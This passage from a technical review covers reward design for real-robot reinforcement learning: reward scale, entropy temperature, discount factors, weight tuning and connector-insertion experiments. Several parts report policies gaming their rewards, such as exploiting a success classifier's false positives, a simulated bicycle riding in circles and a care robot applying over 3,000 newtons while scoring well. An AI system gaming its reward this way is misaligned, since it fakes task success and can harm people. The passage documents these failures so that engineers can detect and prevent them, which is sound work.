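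Some of these faults show up before training. Luo and colleagues propose collecting attempts from the starting policy, labelling each one by hand or from the simulator's records, and scoring them with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score above the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and was correct in all nine of their simulated studies, including seven where they made the prediction in advance. It covers only failures that the starting policy already produces and that somebody thought to label.

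In simulation, they could also fix the reward. After each attempt, they put the objects that the instruction did not name back in their original places, rendered the images again and scored those, so a robot that had wrongly opened the upper drawer appeared to have done nothing. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials instead of 24%, with about the same success rate. Nobody can reset a physical scene this way, so the method does not carry over to training on hardware.

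Training on hardware therefore depends on an audit with a separate measure of success, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises logging the real task metric apart from the training reward. If one in ten reported successes is false, checking 30 of them at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false success. The audit should also count each kind of failure, because a fault can become more common even while the success rate rises, as happened with the drawers. It must continue throughout training, since a policy can discover a flaw at any point. The audit works best when it can detect errors that the reward detector misses. For example, if a camera is used to reward inserting a USB plug, an electrical test catches a plug that looks fully inserted but makes no contact.

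## How do reward scale and term weights affect training?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number $k$ multiplies every return by $k$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A reward of 100 for a finished insertion therefore defines the same task as a reward of 1. But a robot may learn with one and fail with the other, because the size of the rewards affects the training program's updates.

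If a critic's estimates start near 0, multiplying rewards by 100 makes its initial gradient about 100 times larger. For a state with a true value of 0.5, the error grows from about 0.5 to about 50, and the squared error from about 0.25 to about 2,500. Under plain gradient descent, a learning rate that suited the smaller rewards can then make updates overshoot so far that the estimates diverge.

HIL-SERL and many other systems use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. This prevents most of the overshooting, but it also limits how fast the estimates can grow. At HIL-SERL's learning rate of 0.0003, each weight moves by about 0.0003 per update, whatever the reward. A last layer of 256 weights with inputs of about 1 can change the critic's output by at most 0.08 per update. At that rate, the output needs at least 7 updates to reach 0.5 and about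 650 to reach 50. Earlier layers change too, so these figures are only a rough guide. Very small rewards cause the opposite problem, because steps of this size can make the estimates fluctuate by more than the difference in value between a good action and a bad one.

### The reward competes with an entropy bonus

Many robot systems use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the policy for staying random as well as for doing the task. Entropy, written $\mathcal{H}$, measures that randomness, and a weight $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets how much it counts. With every reward multiplied by $k$, the algorithm maximises

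$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(k\,r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}_t\bigr) = k\;\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\Bigl(r_t + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,\mathcal{H}_t\Bigr)$$

Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant $k$ does not change which policy is best. Scaling the reward by $k$ therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the entropy weight by $k$. Only the ratio of reward scale to entropy weight matters, as *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) also points out.

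SAC's ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the robot has two possible actions on the last step of an attempt, one worth 0.9 and the other 0.5. The policy picks the better action 60% of the time. With rewards ten times larger, it picks that action 98% of the time, and with rewards ten times smaller, 51%.

In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) varied the reward scale for a simulated four-legged robot. When rewards were too small, the policy stayed almost uniformly random and failed to exploit them. When they were too large, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and settled on a poor solution. The team found that reward scale was the only setting they had to tune for each task. They used a scale of 5 for four simulated robots, and 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid.

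Later that year, much the same team automated the choice. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, let the designer specify a minimum average entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ instead of a temperature. The program adjusts $\alpha$ by gradient descent on

$$J(\alpha) = \alpha\,\bigl(\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \bar{\mathcal{H}}\bigr)$$

The slope is the policy's current entropy minus the target. The temperature $\alpha$ therefore falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. With this adjustment, multiplying all rewards by $k$ eventually leads to a temperature $k$ times higher and the same policy. The temperature also adjusts during training as the policy improves and collects larger rewards.

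Reward scale still matters when $\alpha$ is tuned automatically, because the critic must represent larger values when rewards are larger, and $\alpha$ takes time to adjust. If Adam updates the logarithm of $\alpha$ at a learning rate of 0.0003, a tenfold change takes about 7,700 updates. With sparse rewards, no reward counteracts the entropy bonus before the first success, so the policy's entropy stays above the target and $\alpha$ keeps falling. When a success arrives, $\alpha$ can be so low that small differences in value make the policy almost deterministic until $\alpha$ recovers. Demonstrations reduce this risk by putting rewards in the replay buffer from the start.

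One way to stop $\alpha$ from falling too far is to set a floor. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline, keeps $\alpha$ at or above 0.018. But a fixed floor makes reward scale matter again. Suppose a sparse reward of 1 is about 100 steps away, the discount factor is 0.97, and one of two actions reaches the reward a step sooner. The value of that action is only 0.0015 higher, so with $\alpha$ at the floor the policy chooses it 52% of the time. With a reward of 100, the policy would choose it more than 99% of the time.

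The designer still has to choose the target entropy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a more conservative target where safety is critical. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions. The underwater vehicle's target is −1.8, so at the floor the entropy bonus is about −0.03 per step and acts like a small time penalty. HIL-SERL avoids this side effect by using the entropy term only in the actor's update, not in the critic's target.

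### How much a delayed success is worth

With a sparse reward of 1, the discount factor sets the scale of nearly every value the critic learns. A success 100 steps away is worth $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ at a discount factor of 0.99, but only $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$ at 0.97. A common rule of thumb for the planning horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which gives 100 steps at 0.99 and about 33 at 0.97. At ten steps per second, that is 10 seconds and about 3.3 seconds.

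Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL with discount factors from 0.96 to 0.985, at ten steps a second and with time limits of 20 to 200 steps. Their memory-card policy takes 4.8 seconds, or about 48 steps, so its discounted return is 0.23 at a discount factor of 0.97. The policy that imitated people takes 8.3 seconds, so its return would be 0.08 even if it always succeeded. The slowest task, handing an object from one arm to the other, takes about 136 steps. At 0.97, success on that task is worth 0.016 at the start of an episode, yet the robot learned to succeed every time. Low values don't prevent learning by themselves, because the critic propagates value back from the success one step at a time, but they make learning more sensitive to errors.

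The right discount factor depends on the control frequency. To keep the same discount per second when the frequency changes from $f_1$ to $f_2$, the new factor has to be

$$\gamma_2 = \gamma_1^{\,f_1/f_2}$$

A discount factor of 0.97 at 10 steps a second is equivalent to about 0.994 at 50 steps a second. If an engineer raises the frequency from 10 to 50 without changing the factor, the discounted value of a success reward of 1 that is ten seconds away drops from 0.05 to about 0.0000002.

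Discounting also affects how much reliability a policy can give up to finish sooner. Luo and colleagues describe their objective as maximising the probability of success, which is exactly true only without discounting. Suppose one policy always succeeds and another finishes 20 steps sooner but sometimes fails. The faster policy has the higher return whenever its success rate exceeds $\gamma^{20}$, which is 82% at a discount factor of 0.99 and 54% at 0.97. HIL-SERL's policies still succeeded in every trial, perhaps because a robot that misses the slot can usually try again within the time limit and so loses only time.

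In the task of whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the team ran every episode for the full 20 steps to remove the incentive for speed. The reward for success always comes after the same delay, so only the success rate affects the return.

A time penalty meant to make a robot faster leaves the order of the policies unchanged as long as failed attempts keep incurring the penalty forever. The same was true of the reward of −1 per step in the first section. Adding a penalty of $c$ per step to a success reward of 1 only multiplies the sparse return by $1 + c/(1-\gamma)$ and subtracts a constant. With $c = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the scale of the return doubles.

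When a reward combines a final bonus with dense terms, the discount factor also affects their relative weight. The underwater vehicle's designers lowered theirs from 0.99 to 0.95 to shorten the planning horizon relative to the bonus for completing the route. This reduces the discounted value of a bonus 100 steps away from 37% to 0.6% of its full amount, while a dense reward on the next step hardly changes.

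### Relative weights decide which behaviour wins

A dense reward is usually a weighted sum of terms. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but changing just one weight can make a different behaviour optimal.

Suppose a robot has 100 steps to insert a plug. It receives 10 for success and loses 1 for each step and $w$ for each unit of contact force, with no discounting. It can insert the plug gently in 60 steps, with forces that add up to 200; force it in within 30 steps, with forces that add up to 500; or avoid contact until time runs out.

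| Force weight $w$ | Gentle insertion | Forceful insertion | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −60 | **−45** | −100 |
| 0.15 | **−80** | −95 | −100 |
| 0.30 | −110 | −170 | **−100** |

The robot learns the intended behaviour only if $w$ lies between 0.1 and 0.25. Outside this range, it either damages connectors or avoids touching the socket. The range depends on the part, the time limit and the control frequency. For example, doubling the frequency doubles the number of per-step penalties, but the robot still receives the success reward only once.

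Published rewards use very different constants. Nigatu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rainbow Deep Q-Learning with Kinematics-Aware Design*, trained two simulated robots that cooperate to put pegs into six holes, one moving the peg and the other tilting the platform with the holes. On an ordinary step, the reward is

$$r = -0.01 - d + 50\,[\Delta d]_+ + 200\,[0.03 - d]_+$$

where $d$ is the distance to the hole in metres, $\Delta d$ is the reduction in distance since the last step, and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Leaving the permitted workspace earns −3 instead. A new insertion earns $150 + 25N + 80\,(1 - t/60)$, where $N$ is the number of holes filled so far, including this one, and $t$ is the time in seconds. Each movement command shifts a robot by 2 cm.

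These constants work only for distances in metres. The table shows what would happen if someone used the formula unchanged with distances in millimetres.

| Event | Reward in metres | Reward in millimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from 10 cm to 8 cm from the hole | 0.91 | 920 |
| Moving back to 10 cm | −0.11 | −100 |
| Staying 1 cm from the hole | 3.98 | −10 |
| Leaving the workspace | −3 | −3 |
| First insertion, after 30 seconds | 215 | 215 |

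The formula rewards moving closer but barely penalises moving away, the same flaw that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. With distances in metres, the flaw is nearly harmless, because one trip back and forth earns 0.80 and matching the reward for the first insertion would take about 540 steps. In millimetres, the same trip earns 820, almost four times as much as the insertion. The penalty for leaving the workspace is also now far smaller than the penalty for staying inside it 10 cm from the hole. The bonus for getting within 3 cm of the hole is effectively gone, because its threshold of 0.03 now means 0.03 mm. Nigatu and colleagues, who used metres, report reliable insertions in simulation.

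Dividing every distance by a reference length, such as the depth of the hole, prevents this kind of mistake because the ratio is the same in any unit. It also makes constants easier to compare. A weight of 50 on progress is easier to interpret when it is described as a reward of 1 for each 2 cm step towards the hole, against about 200 for an insertion.

*DenseReward* sets the weight of its progress reward from the maximum episode length, $T_{\max}$ steps. In simulated tasks, its trained model scores progress between 0 and 1 after every block of $C = 5$ actions. Each score is multiplied by $C/T_{\max}$ and added to a success reward of 1. An episode contains at most $T_{\max}/C$ blocks, so the weighted scores add up to at most 1. Without discounting, no failed attempt can outscore a successful one. However, a policy that hovers at a score of 0.9 can still earn more on average than a riskier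 one that succeeds only half the time. The rule also relies on the model using most of its range, and some models don't. Nie and colleagues' progress model, for example, gives outputs close to zero.

### Normalising the reward

Reward scaling was already known to cause problems before SAC. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2017) found that rescaling rewards in simulated locomotion could greatly change the results of DDPG, which DDPGfD builds on, and that the effect varied by task. Engineers have since adopted several ways to set the scale automatically.

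The simplest way to normalise rewards is to divide each one by a running estimate of the standard deviation of rewards or returns. This suits dense rewards of unknown size but can work badly with sparse ones. If one transition in 1,000 earns a reward of 1, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.032 and normalisation turns the 1 into 32. Once the policy has improved and one transition in 50 earns that reward, normalisation turns it into 7. A replay buffer should therefore store raw rewards, which the program normalises when it draws a batch. Otherwise the buffer will hold equal rewards at different scales.

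Subtracting the average reward as well is riskier. It adds the same constant to every step, so it rewards or punishes the robot for making the episode longer. With an average of 0.01, every unsuccessful step earns −0.01 instead of 0, which gives the robot an incentive to end the episode by crashing.

PopArt, a method that van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, normalises the critic's targets and leaves the rewards alone. The critic computes $Q = \sigma\,(w \cdot h + b) + \mu$, where $h$ is the output of the last hidden layer and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets. When these change to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, the program rewrites the last layer:

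$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

Substituting these into the formula gives exactly the same $Q$ as before, so a sudden large reward does not corrupt what the critic has already learned. The network only has to output numbers of ordinary size.

Nigatu and colleagues instead limit the effect of large errors by clipping the gradients and using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, commonly 1. With that threshold, an error of 200 changes the critic no more per update than an error of 2. This keeps training stable, but the critic takes longer to learn the size of a large bonus.

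None of these methods corrects a bad ratio between two terms, so a force penalty that is too heavy is still too heavy after normalisation. They are hardly necessary for a sparse reward of 1, since its returns always lie between 0 and 1.

### How people tune rewards

Most designers find their weights by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same for all eight driving publications whose authors described their process. Of the ten papers it studied closely, only one fully specified the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step. Another lab cannot tell what a published weight means without those details.

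Booth and colleagues then tested whether a good reward stays good when other settings change. They used a small simulated grid in which an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. They ranked 5,196 such rewards by how well agents did at the real task, then repeated the test with a different discount factor, learning rate or algorithm. The rankings were largely uncorrelated. An engineer who tunes the weights and later changes the discount factor may therefore have to retune the weights.

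In a second experiment, 30 experts chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. 68% chose a reward that was overfitted to their algorithm and settings, and 53% wrote one whose highest-scoring policy did not do the task. Many had treated the reward as a grade for each situation, forgetting that the algorithm adds up the grades over time. An agent rewarded just for not being thirsty can collect that reward at every step by staying beside the water. The reward for this small grid task had only four numbers to set, and a robot reward often has more.

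Tools can help people choose reward weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. The participants saw 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, along with each clip's return under the current weights. Six of them also saw a score for how well the returns agreed with the expert. Ignoring ties, the score is the number of pairs the returns put in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total, so 12 right and 3 wrong gives 0.6. Policies trained with these six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small and results varied widely within them, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

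The method is useful for physical robots because it doesn't require a training run for each new set of weights. Participants changed their weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it. If each change had required an hour of robot training, designing one reward would have taken more than a working week. A lab could record a few dozen varied attempts, rank them by hand and reject any weights that rank them incorrectly. This check can't catch an exploit that doesn't appear in the recordings.

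### How many tuning runs a robot can afford

Automated reward searches in simulation use more training runs than a single robot could perform. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, a program trains a policy with it, and the model revises the reward based on the result. In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, eight candidate rewards led to success rates between 0% and 89%. Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the model mostly adjusted coefficients.

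A full search in that benchmark trains 40 policies. In the button-pressing example, each policy trained for a million steps, which would take a real arm 28 hours at ten steps a second. Forty such runs would take 46 days of continuous training. Methods designed for hardware need less data, but robot time still limits the number of runs. The table shows how many runs fit into 40 hours, based on training times from HIL-SERL and from a real three-fingered hand that Haarnoja and colleagues trained to turn a valve using camera images.

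| Task | Hours per run | Runs in 40 hours | Settings, with two runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 16 | 8 |
| Timing belt | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Turning a valve | 20 | 2 | 1 |

Trying three values for each of three weights means testing 27 combinations, more than any of these tasks allows. Evaluation also takes robot time, since reliably distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 attempts per policy, or 50 minutes at 15 seconds per attempt. Engineers can therefore compare only a few weightings on real robots, and small measured differences between them will usually be noise.

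A search also optimises whatever score it uses. In the same benchmark, a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point. On a physical robot, the controller should limit force so that no choice of weights can override the limit.

### What a sparse reward leaves to tune

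A sparse reward removes most of the weights, but someone still has to choose the discount factor, the time limit, the control frequency, the target entropy and the threshold of the success detector. HIL-SERL's settings varied little between tasks. The learning rate was 0.0003 on every task, though for Jenga the team cut it to a tenth of that once the policy reached 70% success. The discount factor and time limit varied more, and they need to match each other. With a discount factor of 0.97, a success at the end of a 200-step episode is worth only 0.002 at the start.

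Any small penalty added to the sparse reward needs a weight as well. HIL-SERL's penalty for gripper actions has to be small compared with the discounted value of success, which is lower than the reward of 1 that the robot eventually receives. Picking up and inserting the USB plug takes about 67 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.98, success is worth 0.26 at the start. If the penalty were 0.1 per gripper action, a robot that closed its gripper, opened it to correct a bad grasp and closed it again would lose up to 0.3, and would get a higher return by never picking up the plug.

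## What do insertion and assembly experiments on real robots show?

An ideal test of sparse and dense rewards would train the same robot on the same connector with each reward, repeat every run several times, and change nothing else. Labs rarely do this on hardware because each run takes hours. Most experiments change the reward along with something else, such as the demonstrations, the controller or the starting position. They also measure different outcomes. A reward can speed up learning without improving the final policy, and a policy that always succeeds can start to fail when the socket moves by a millimetre.

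### Speed of learning

In 2017, Vecerik and colleagues trained a real arm to insert a clip. DDPGfD, which adds demonstrations to DDPG, learned faster with a sparse reward than DDPG did with a hand-tuned two-phase reward. The curves come from only two runs. If that means two runs per method, both DDPGfD runs would come out ahead one time in six even if the methods were equally good. The comparison also changes both the use of demonstrations and the reward, so it cannot show which change sped up learning.

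The team's simulated experiments separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the reward. The team trained both algorithms with both rewards on four tasks: a peg, a hard drive that has to face the right way, a two-pronged clip, and a cable made of 20 linked segments. The results cover 64 trials. DDPG had DDPGfD's other improvements, such as multi-step returns, so the demonstrations were the main difference between the algorithms. DDPGfD always outperformed DDPG, even when DDPG had the shaped reward, and its results varied less. With demonstrations, switching from the shaped reward to the sparse one made little difference. The team scored every policy by the shaped reward it collected, which if anything favoured the policies trained on that reward.

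How an algorithm uses its demonstrations can affect training speed far more than this. In *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position*, Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018) kept a sparse reward and estimated that their system trained about 60 times faster than the 2017 one. They trained the networks on the demonstrations before the robot moved, and added a copying term that faded during training. They also recorded 20 to 30 deliberate failures and trained the critic to distinguish them from the successful demonstrations.

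The critic was also trained to predict how far through a successful demonstration each step came. A dense progress reward uses the same kind of information, but this prediction only helped to train the critic's network. It was not part of the return, so the policy could not increase its return by exploiting it. In simulated tests, removing the prediction slowed learning slightly, while removing the copying term slowed it a lot.

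The real arm learned to insert a peg or a clip into a fixed socket in about 2,000 steps, or 6.5 minutes of movement. The team then moved the socket opening by 2 to 4 cm between episodes. After 20 minutes of movement, which took 1.5 to 2.5 hours with resets and computation, average success was 97% for the peg and 77% for the clip. The clip policies reached 98% when training continued for five times as many steps, or about eight hours in all. The 77% therefore reflected how fast the robot learned rather than how well it could eventually do. Success rates in many later comparisons have the same limitation because training stops after a short fixed time.

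### Final success on the USB connector

The 2019 experiments by Schoettler and colleagues tested sparse and dense rewards on the same real connector. Their full dense reward was

$$r_t = -\alpha\,\lVert x_t - x^*\rVert_1 - \frac{\beta}{\lVert x_t - x^*\rVert_2 + \varepsilon} - \varphi f_z$$

where $x_t$ is the position of the gripper, $x^*$ is the target position, $f_z$ is the vertical force and $\varepsilon$ is a very small number. The constants were $\alpha = 100$, $\beta = 0.002$ and $\varphi = 0.1$. The sign of $\varphi$ flipped once the distance indicated a full insertion.

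The minus sign on the middle term looks like a misprint, because it makes the term subtract more as the plug gets closer to its goal. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible and the plug is directly above the goal, the first two terms total −2.1 at both 20 mm and 1 mm, and peak at −0.9 at about 4.5 mm. With a plus sign, the term would be a bonus for completing the last few millimetres, which is presumably what the team intended. If the code also contained the minus sign, this reward favoured stopping short of the goal, and the results would be weak evidence about dense rewards in general.

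The team tested each reward with no prior knowledge, with demonstrations, and with a residual policy learned on top of a simple controller that knew where the socket was. They used two algorithms, SAC and TD3. TD3 is an improved version of DDPG that always chooses the same action in a given state, apart from random noise of a fixed size during training. The table shows success rates over 25 attempts with the finished policy.

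| Prior knowledge | Reward | Exact goal position | Goal off by up to 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dense | 28% | 20% |
| None | Sparse, SAC | 16% | 8% |
| None | Sparse, TD3 | 44% | 28% |
| None | Image, SAC | 36% | 32% |
| None | Image, TD3 | 28% | 28% |
| Demonstrations | Sparse, TD3 | 100% | 32% |
| Demonstrations | Image, TD3 | 88% | 60% |
| Controller | Dense | 100% | 84% |
| Controller | Sparse, SAC | 88% | 84% |
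| Controller | Sparse, TD3 | 100% | 36% |
| Controller | Image, SAC | 100% | 80% |
| Controller | Image, TD3 | 0% | 0% |
| Controller without learning | None | 100% | 60% |

With 25 attempts per cell, many of these gaps could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, shows roughly how large a gap must be to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If one policy succeeds every time, the other must fail at least six times, a gap of 24 percentage points. When success rates are around 50%, the gap must be about eight attempts, or 32 points.

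Without prior knowledge, the dense reward led to 7 successes, and the sparse reward led to 4 with SAC and 11 with TD3. None of these differences passes the test, so the experiment does not show which reward is better in this case. Demonstrations had a much clearer effect, raising TD3 with the sparse reward from 11 successes to 25. However, the test accounts only for chance variation in the 25 attempts, and a second training run with the same settings could produce a better or worse policy.

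The controller also appears to help, since policies trained on top of it succeeded in 100% of attempts with the dense reward and 88% or 100% with the sparse one, a gap of only three attempts. But the controller alone already inserted the plug every time when it was given the exact goal, so learning could not improve on it.

The Model-E, a waterproof connector that needs more force and more precise alignment, is a better test of learning. The controller alone inserted it in 52% of attempts. Adding a residual policy raised this to 100%, both with the dense reward and with SAC and the image reward. Without the controller, policies trained with the dense reward never inserted the Model-E, and they inserted the D-Sub, a connector with several pins, in 16% of attempts. The team could not detect electrical contact on these two connectors, so they have no sparse-reward results for them. They also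 never combined demonstrations with the dense reward, which would have shown whether the dense reward adds anything once the robot has demonstrations.

The text of Schoettler and colleagues' paper doesn't match its tables in several places. They write that all methods achieved very high success rates with the sparse reward, but the table shows 16% and 44% for learning without prior knowledge. They write that final USB performance was substantially better with sparse rewards than with the dense reward, but the table shows no reliable advantage. They describe SAC and TD3 as comparable when added to the controller, but with the image reward and an exact goal, SAC succeeded every time on all three connectors, while TD3 succeeded 52% of the time on the D-Sub and never on the other two. For the Model-E with a displaced goal, the text gives 16 successes out of 25 and the table gives 19.

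### A closer start can replace demonstrations

A year later, much the same team (Schoettler, Nair and colleagues, 2020, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Industrial Insertion Tasks*) trained a policy to insert a Model-E connector with a sparse reward and no demonstrations. They ran SAC on the real robot for 2 hours and 20 minutes, and the robot began to succeed repeatedly after 1 hour and 20 minutes. The finished policy inserted the connector in every test when the goal position was exact. It did equally well at fitting a gear onto a shaft.

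Each attempt started only 5 mm above the socket, compared with 5 cm above the final position in the 2019 experiments, and the robot could not leave a cylinder with a radius of 3 cm and a height of 4 cm. The later system also had a more precise position controller, so the starting position may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a short distance and a small workspace make random movements much more likely to produce the first success. Choosing them also requires prior knowledge of roughly where the socket is.

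In *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Luo, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) tried pure reinforcement learning methods on three industrial connectors, and none learned to insert them. A modified DDPGfD learned all three using a sparse reward, demonstrations and occasional corrections.

In one reported failure, the plug slips down beside the socket, where a distance reward can also trap it. A sparse reward does not penalise lifting the plug, but it does not reward it either. With either reward, a person can fix the problem by steering the plug back above the socket. About ten such corrections were enough for the robot to learn the task.

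This study also has by far the most test data, with 13,096 attempts. The policies succeeded in 99.8% of them, and most of the failures involved the USB connector. In a separate task, the robot inserted an HDMI plug into a socket held by a second, moving robot. After 12 hours of training with 25 demonstrations, it succeeded in all 1,637 test episodes. It took 1.09 seconds on average, compared with 1.04 seconds for two people holding the plug by hand.

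Trial counts this large matter for factories because 20 successes out of 20, a common result in this field, are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. With 1,637 successes out of 1,637, that lower limit rises to 99.8%. Luo and colleagues did not test a dense reward. They argued that extracting the measurements needed for shaping takes too much engineering, but for many of their tests they computed the sparse reward from the gripper's exact position, which would have been enough for a simple distance reward.

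### What happens when the socket moves

In the 2019 USB experiments, an error of up to 1 mm in the goal position reduced success from 100% to 32% for the policy trained with demonstrations and a sparse reward. Results from the residual policies suggest that this drop was due to the learning algorithm rather than the sparse reward. With the same sparse reward and controller, success under this error was 36% with TD3 and 84% with SAC, a gap of 12 attempts, which is far more than chance would explain. The dense reward with the controller also reached 84%.

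Schoettler and colleagues attribute the difference to how the algorithms explore. TD3 quickly learns to repeat a movement that earns a high reward, while SAC keeps varying its actions and so learns to succeed from slightly different positions. The team used demonstrations only with TD3, so the drop to 32% may be mostly due to TD3.

Learning clearly improved robustness on the hardest connector, the Model-E. With a displaced goal, the controller alone inserted it in 24% of attempts, while a residual policy trained with the dense reward did so in 76%. The increase on the USB connector, from 60% to 84%, could be due to chance.

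The 2020 policies that learned from scratch with SAC were also sensitive to error. On the Model-E connector, success fell from 100% to 32% with an error of up to 2 mm, and to 0% with an error of up to 3 mm. A hand-written search that tried points along a spiral inserted the connector every time, even with the larger error, but took about 27 seconds. Schoettler and colleagues trained a policy in simulation on sockets with varying positions and sizes, using a dense reward there and a sparse one on the real robot. After at most 20 real attempts per task, it succeeded every time on both the connector and the gear, and took 8.2 seconds on the connector with the larger error.

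They concluded that the policy had mainly learned a useful way of searching from the simulator. When they removed the randomness from its actions, the success rate with the 3 mm error fell to 44%. The policy then got stuck at the edge of the socket, where small random movements had previously freed it.

Varying the socket's position during training on the real robot also works. In the 2018 study, Vecerik and colleagues moved the socket before each episode, and the robot learned this version of the task only when it had camera input. Because the clip was flexible and the socket moved, the robot's joint positions could not be used to check for success, so an image classifier provided the sparse reward. Policies occasionally exploited the classifier's false positives. The team suspected this happened because each policy received the classifier's internal features as part of its input. They trained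 a second classifier, whose features the policy did not receive, and gave the reward only when both classifiers' confidence in success was above 88%.

In the industrial study, Luo and colleagues got a similar effect without moving the socket. They varied the robot's starting position and expressed every measurement relative to it, so for the policy, each new start was equivalent to a new socket position. They then moved the real socket and turned it by 45°. Without further training, the policies still succeeded in at least 98.5% of attempts on every connector. Policies that used cameras succeeded in over 95% of 50 attempts while a person moved the board by hand. In a harder test, the robot had to find a keyhole by touch alone, starting up to 5 mm off centre in each direction. It succeeded in 87 of 100 attempts, but only after training that began with no offset and gradually increased it.

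Sensing also explains much of the robustness in a recent assembly study. In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) used a sparse reward to train residual policies on top of a policy from simulation. One version received camera images, and the other received an estimate of the goal position that was off by up to 1 mm. Both learned from the same kind of reward, but when the team moved the socket by 2 cm, the version with images did 20.8% better on average across the tested positions.

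A study in simulation suggests that the order in which a robot receives the rewards could matter too. Luo and colleagues (2020) trained an arm to reach a block whose position it estimated from a single camera. They used a dense reward computed from the estimates, a sparse reward for touching the block, or a schedule that started with the dense reward and later switched to the sparse one. With the camera correctly aligned, the arm succeeded 95% of the time with the sparse reward and 100% with the other two. Shifting the camera by 5° and 10° made the position estimates worse, and success fell to 50% and 33% with the sparse reward but stayed at about 100% with the schedule.

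The sparse reward was accurate in these runs, but the policy received wrong positions as input. The switched policies received equally wrong positions and still succeeded, so the task remained possible. More likely, the robot found too few successes to learn from. In a harder simulated task, lifting the block, the success rate was 60% with the sparse reward, 65% with the dense one and 99% with the switch. The team's "sparse" reward for lifting also gave credit for touching and grasping, so it was a staged reward. Both tasks tolerate errors of centimetres, and the team ran no real-robot tests, so the benefit may not carry over to insertion.

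### Does the reward or the prior knowledge explain the results?

In one recent experiment, a sparse reward seemed to work much better than a dense one. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a real arm to insert an industrial connector module with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. The full system, which builds on HIL-SERL, succeeded in 95% of attempts with a sparse reward, while a version with a dense reward succeeded in 5%. Each version trained for three hours, with three runs and 20 test attempts per run.

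However, the dense version also lacked everything else that helped the robot in the full system: demonstrations, human corrections, and a division of the task into steps. In the full system, a program moved the connector into contact and pressed down with constant force, while the policy controlled only two sideways directions and one rotation. The dense version had to control the downward movement as well.

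| Version | Reward | Programmed steps | Demonstrations | Corrections | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Sparse | Yes | Yes | Yes | 95% |
| No corrections | Sparse | Yes | Yes | No | 45% |
| No demonstrations or corrections | Sparse | Yes | No | No | 35% |
| Dense reward | Dense | No | No | No | 5% |
| Random actions | None | Not stated | No | No | 2% |

The first three versions used the same kind of reward, but their success rates ranged from 35% to 95%. Corrections made the biggest difference. The gap between 35% and 45% is small enough to be due to chance.

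The dense reward was also poor. It was the negative vertical distance to the goal, so it didn't measure whether the connector was at the right angle or above the opening. Most attempts ended with the connector pressed against the surface above the socket, where it couldn't move further down and no other movement improved the reward. A reward with terms for sideways position and angle could have done better. Stranghöner and colleagues conclude that well-chosen prior knowledge can guide exploration better than a hand-written reward. Their results support this for the reward they tested, but don't show that adding a good dense reward to the full system would make it worse.

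*SPARR* provides a cleaner test of prior knowledge because the two methods it compares differ in little else. For each of ten assembly tasks, Guo and colleagues trained a policy in simulation with a dense reward, then recorded 20 of its successes on the real robot. SERL used these recordings and a sparse reward to train a new policy. The researchers' own method also used a sparse reward and the same number of recordings, but it kept the simulation policy running and learned only a correction to its actions. Both methods trained for half an hour per task, without human help.

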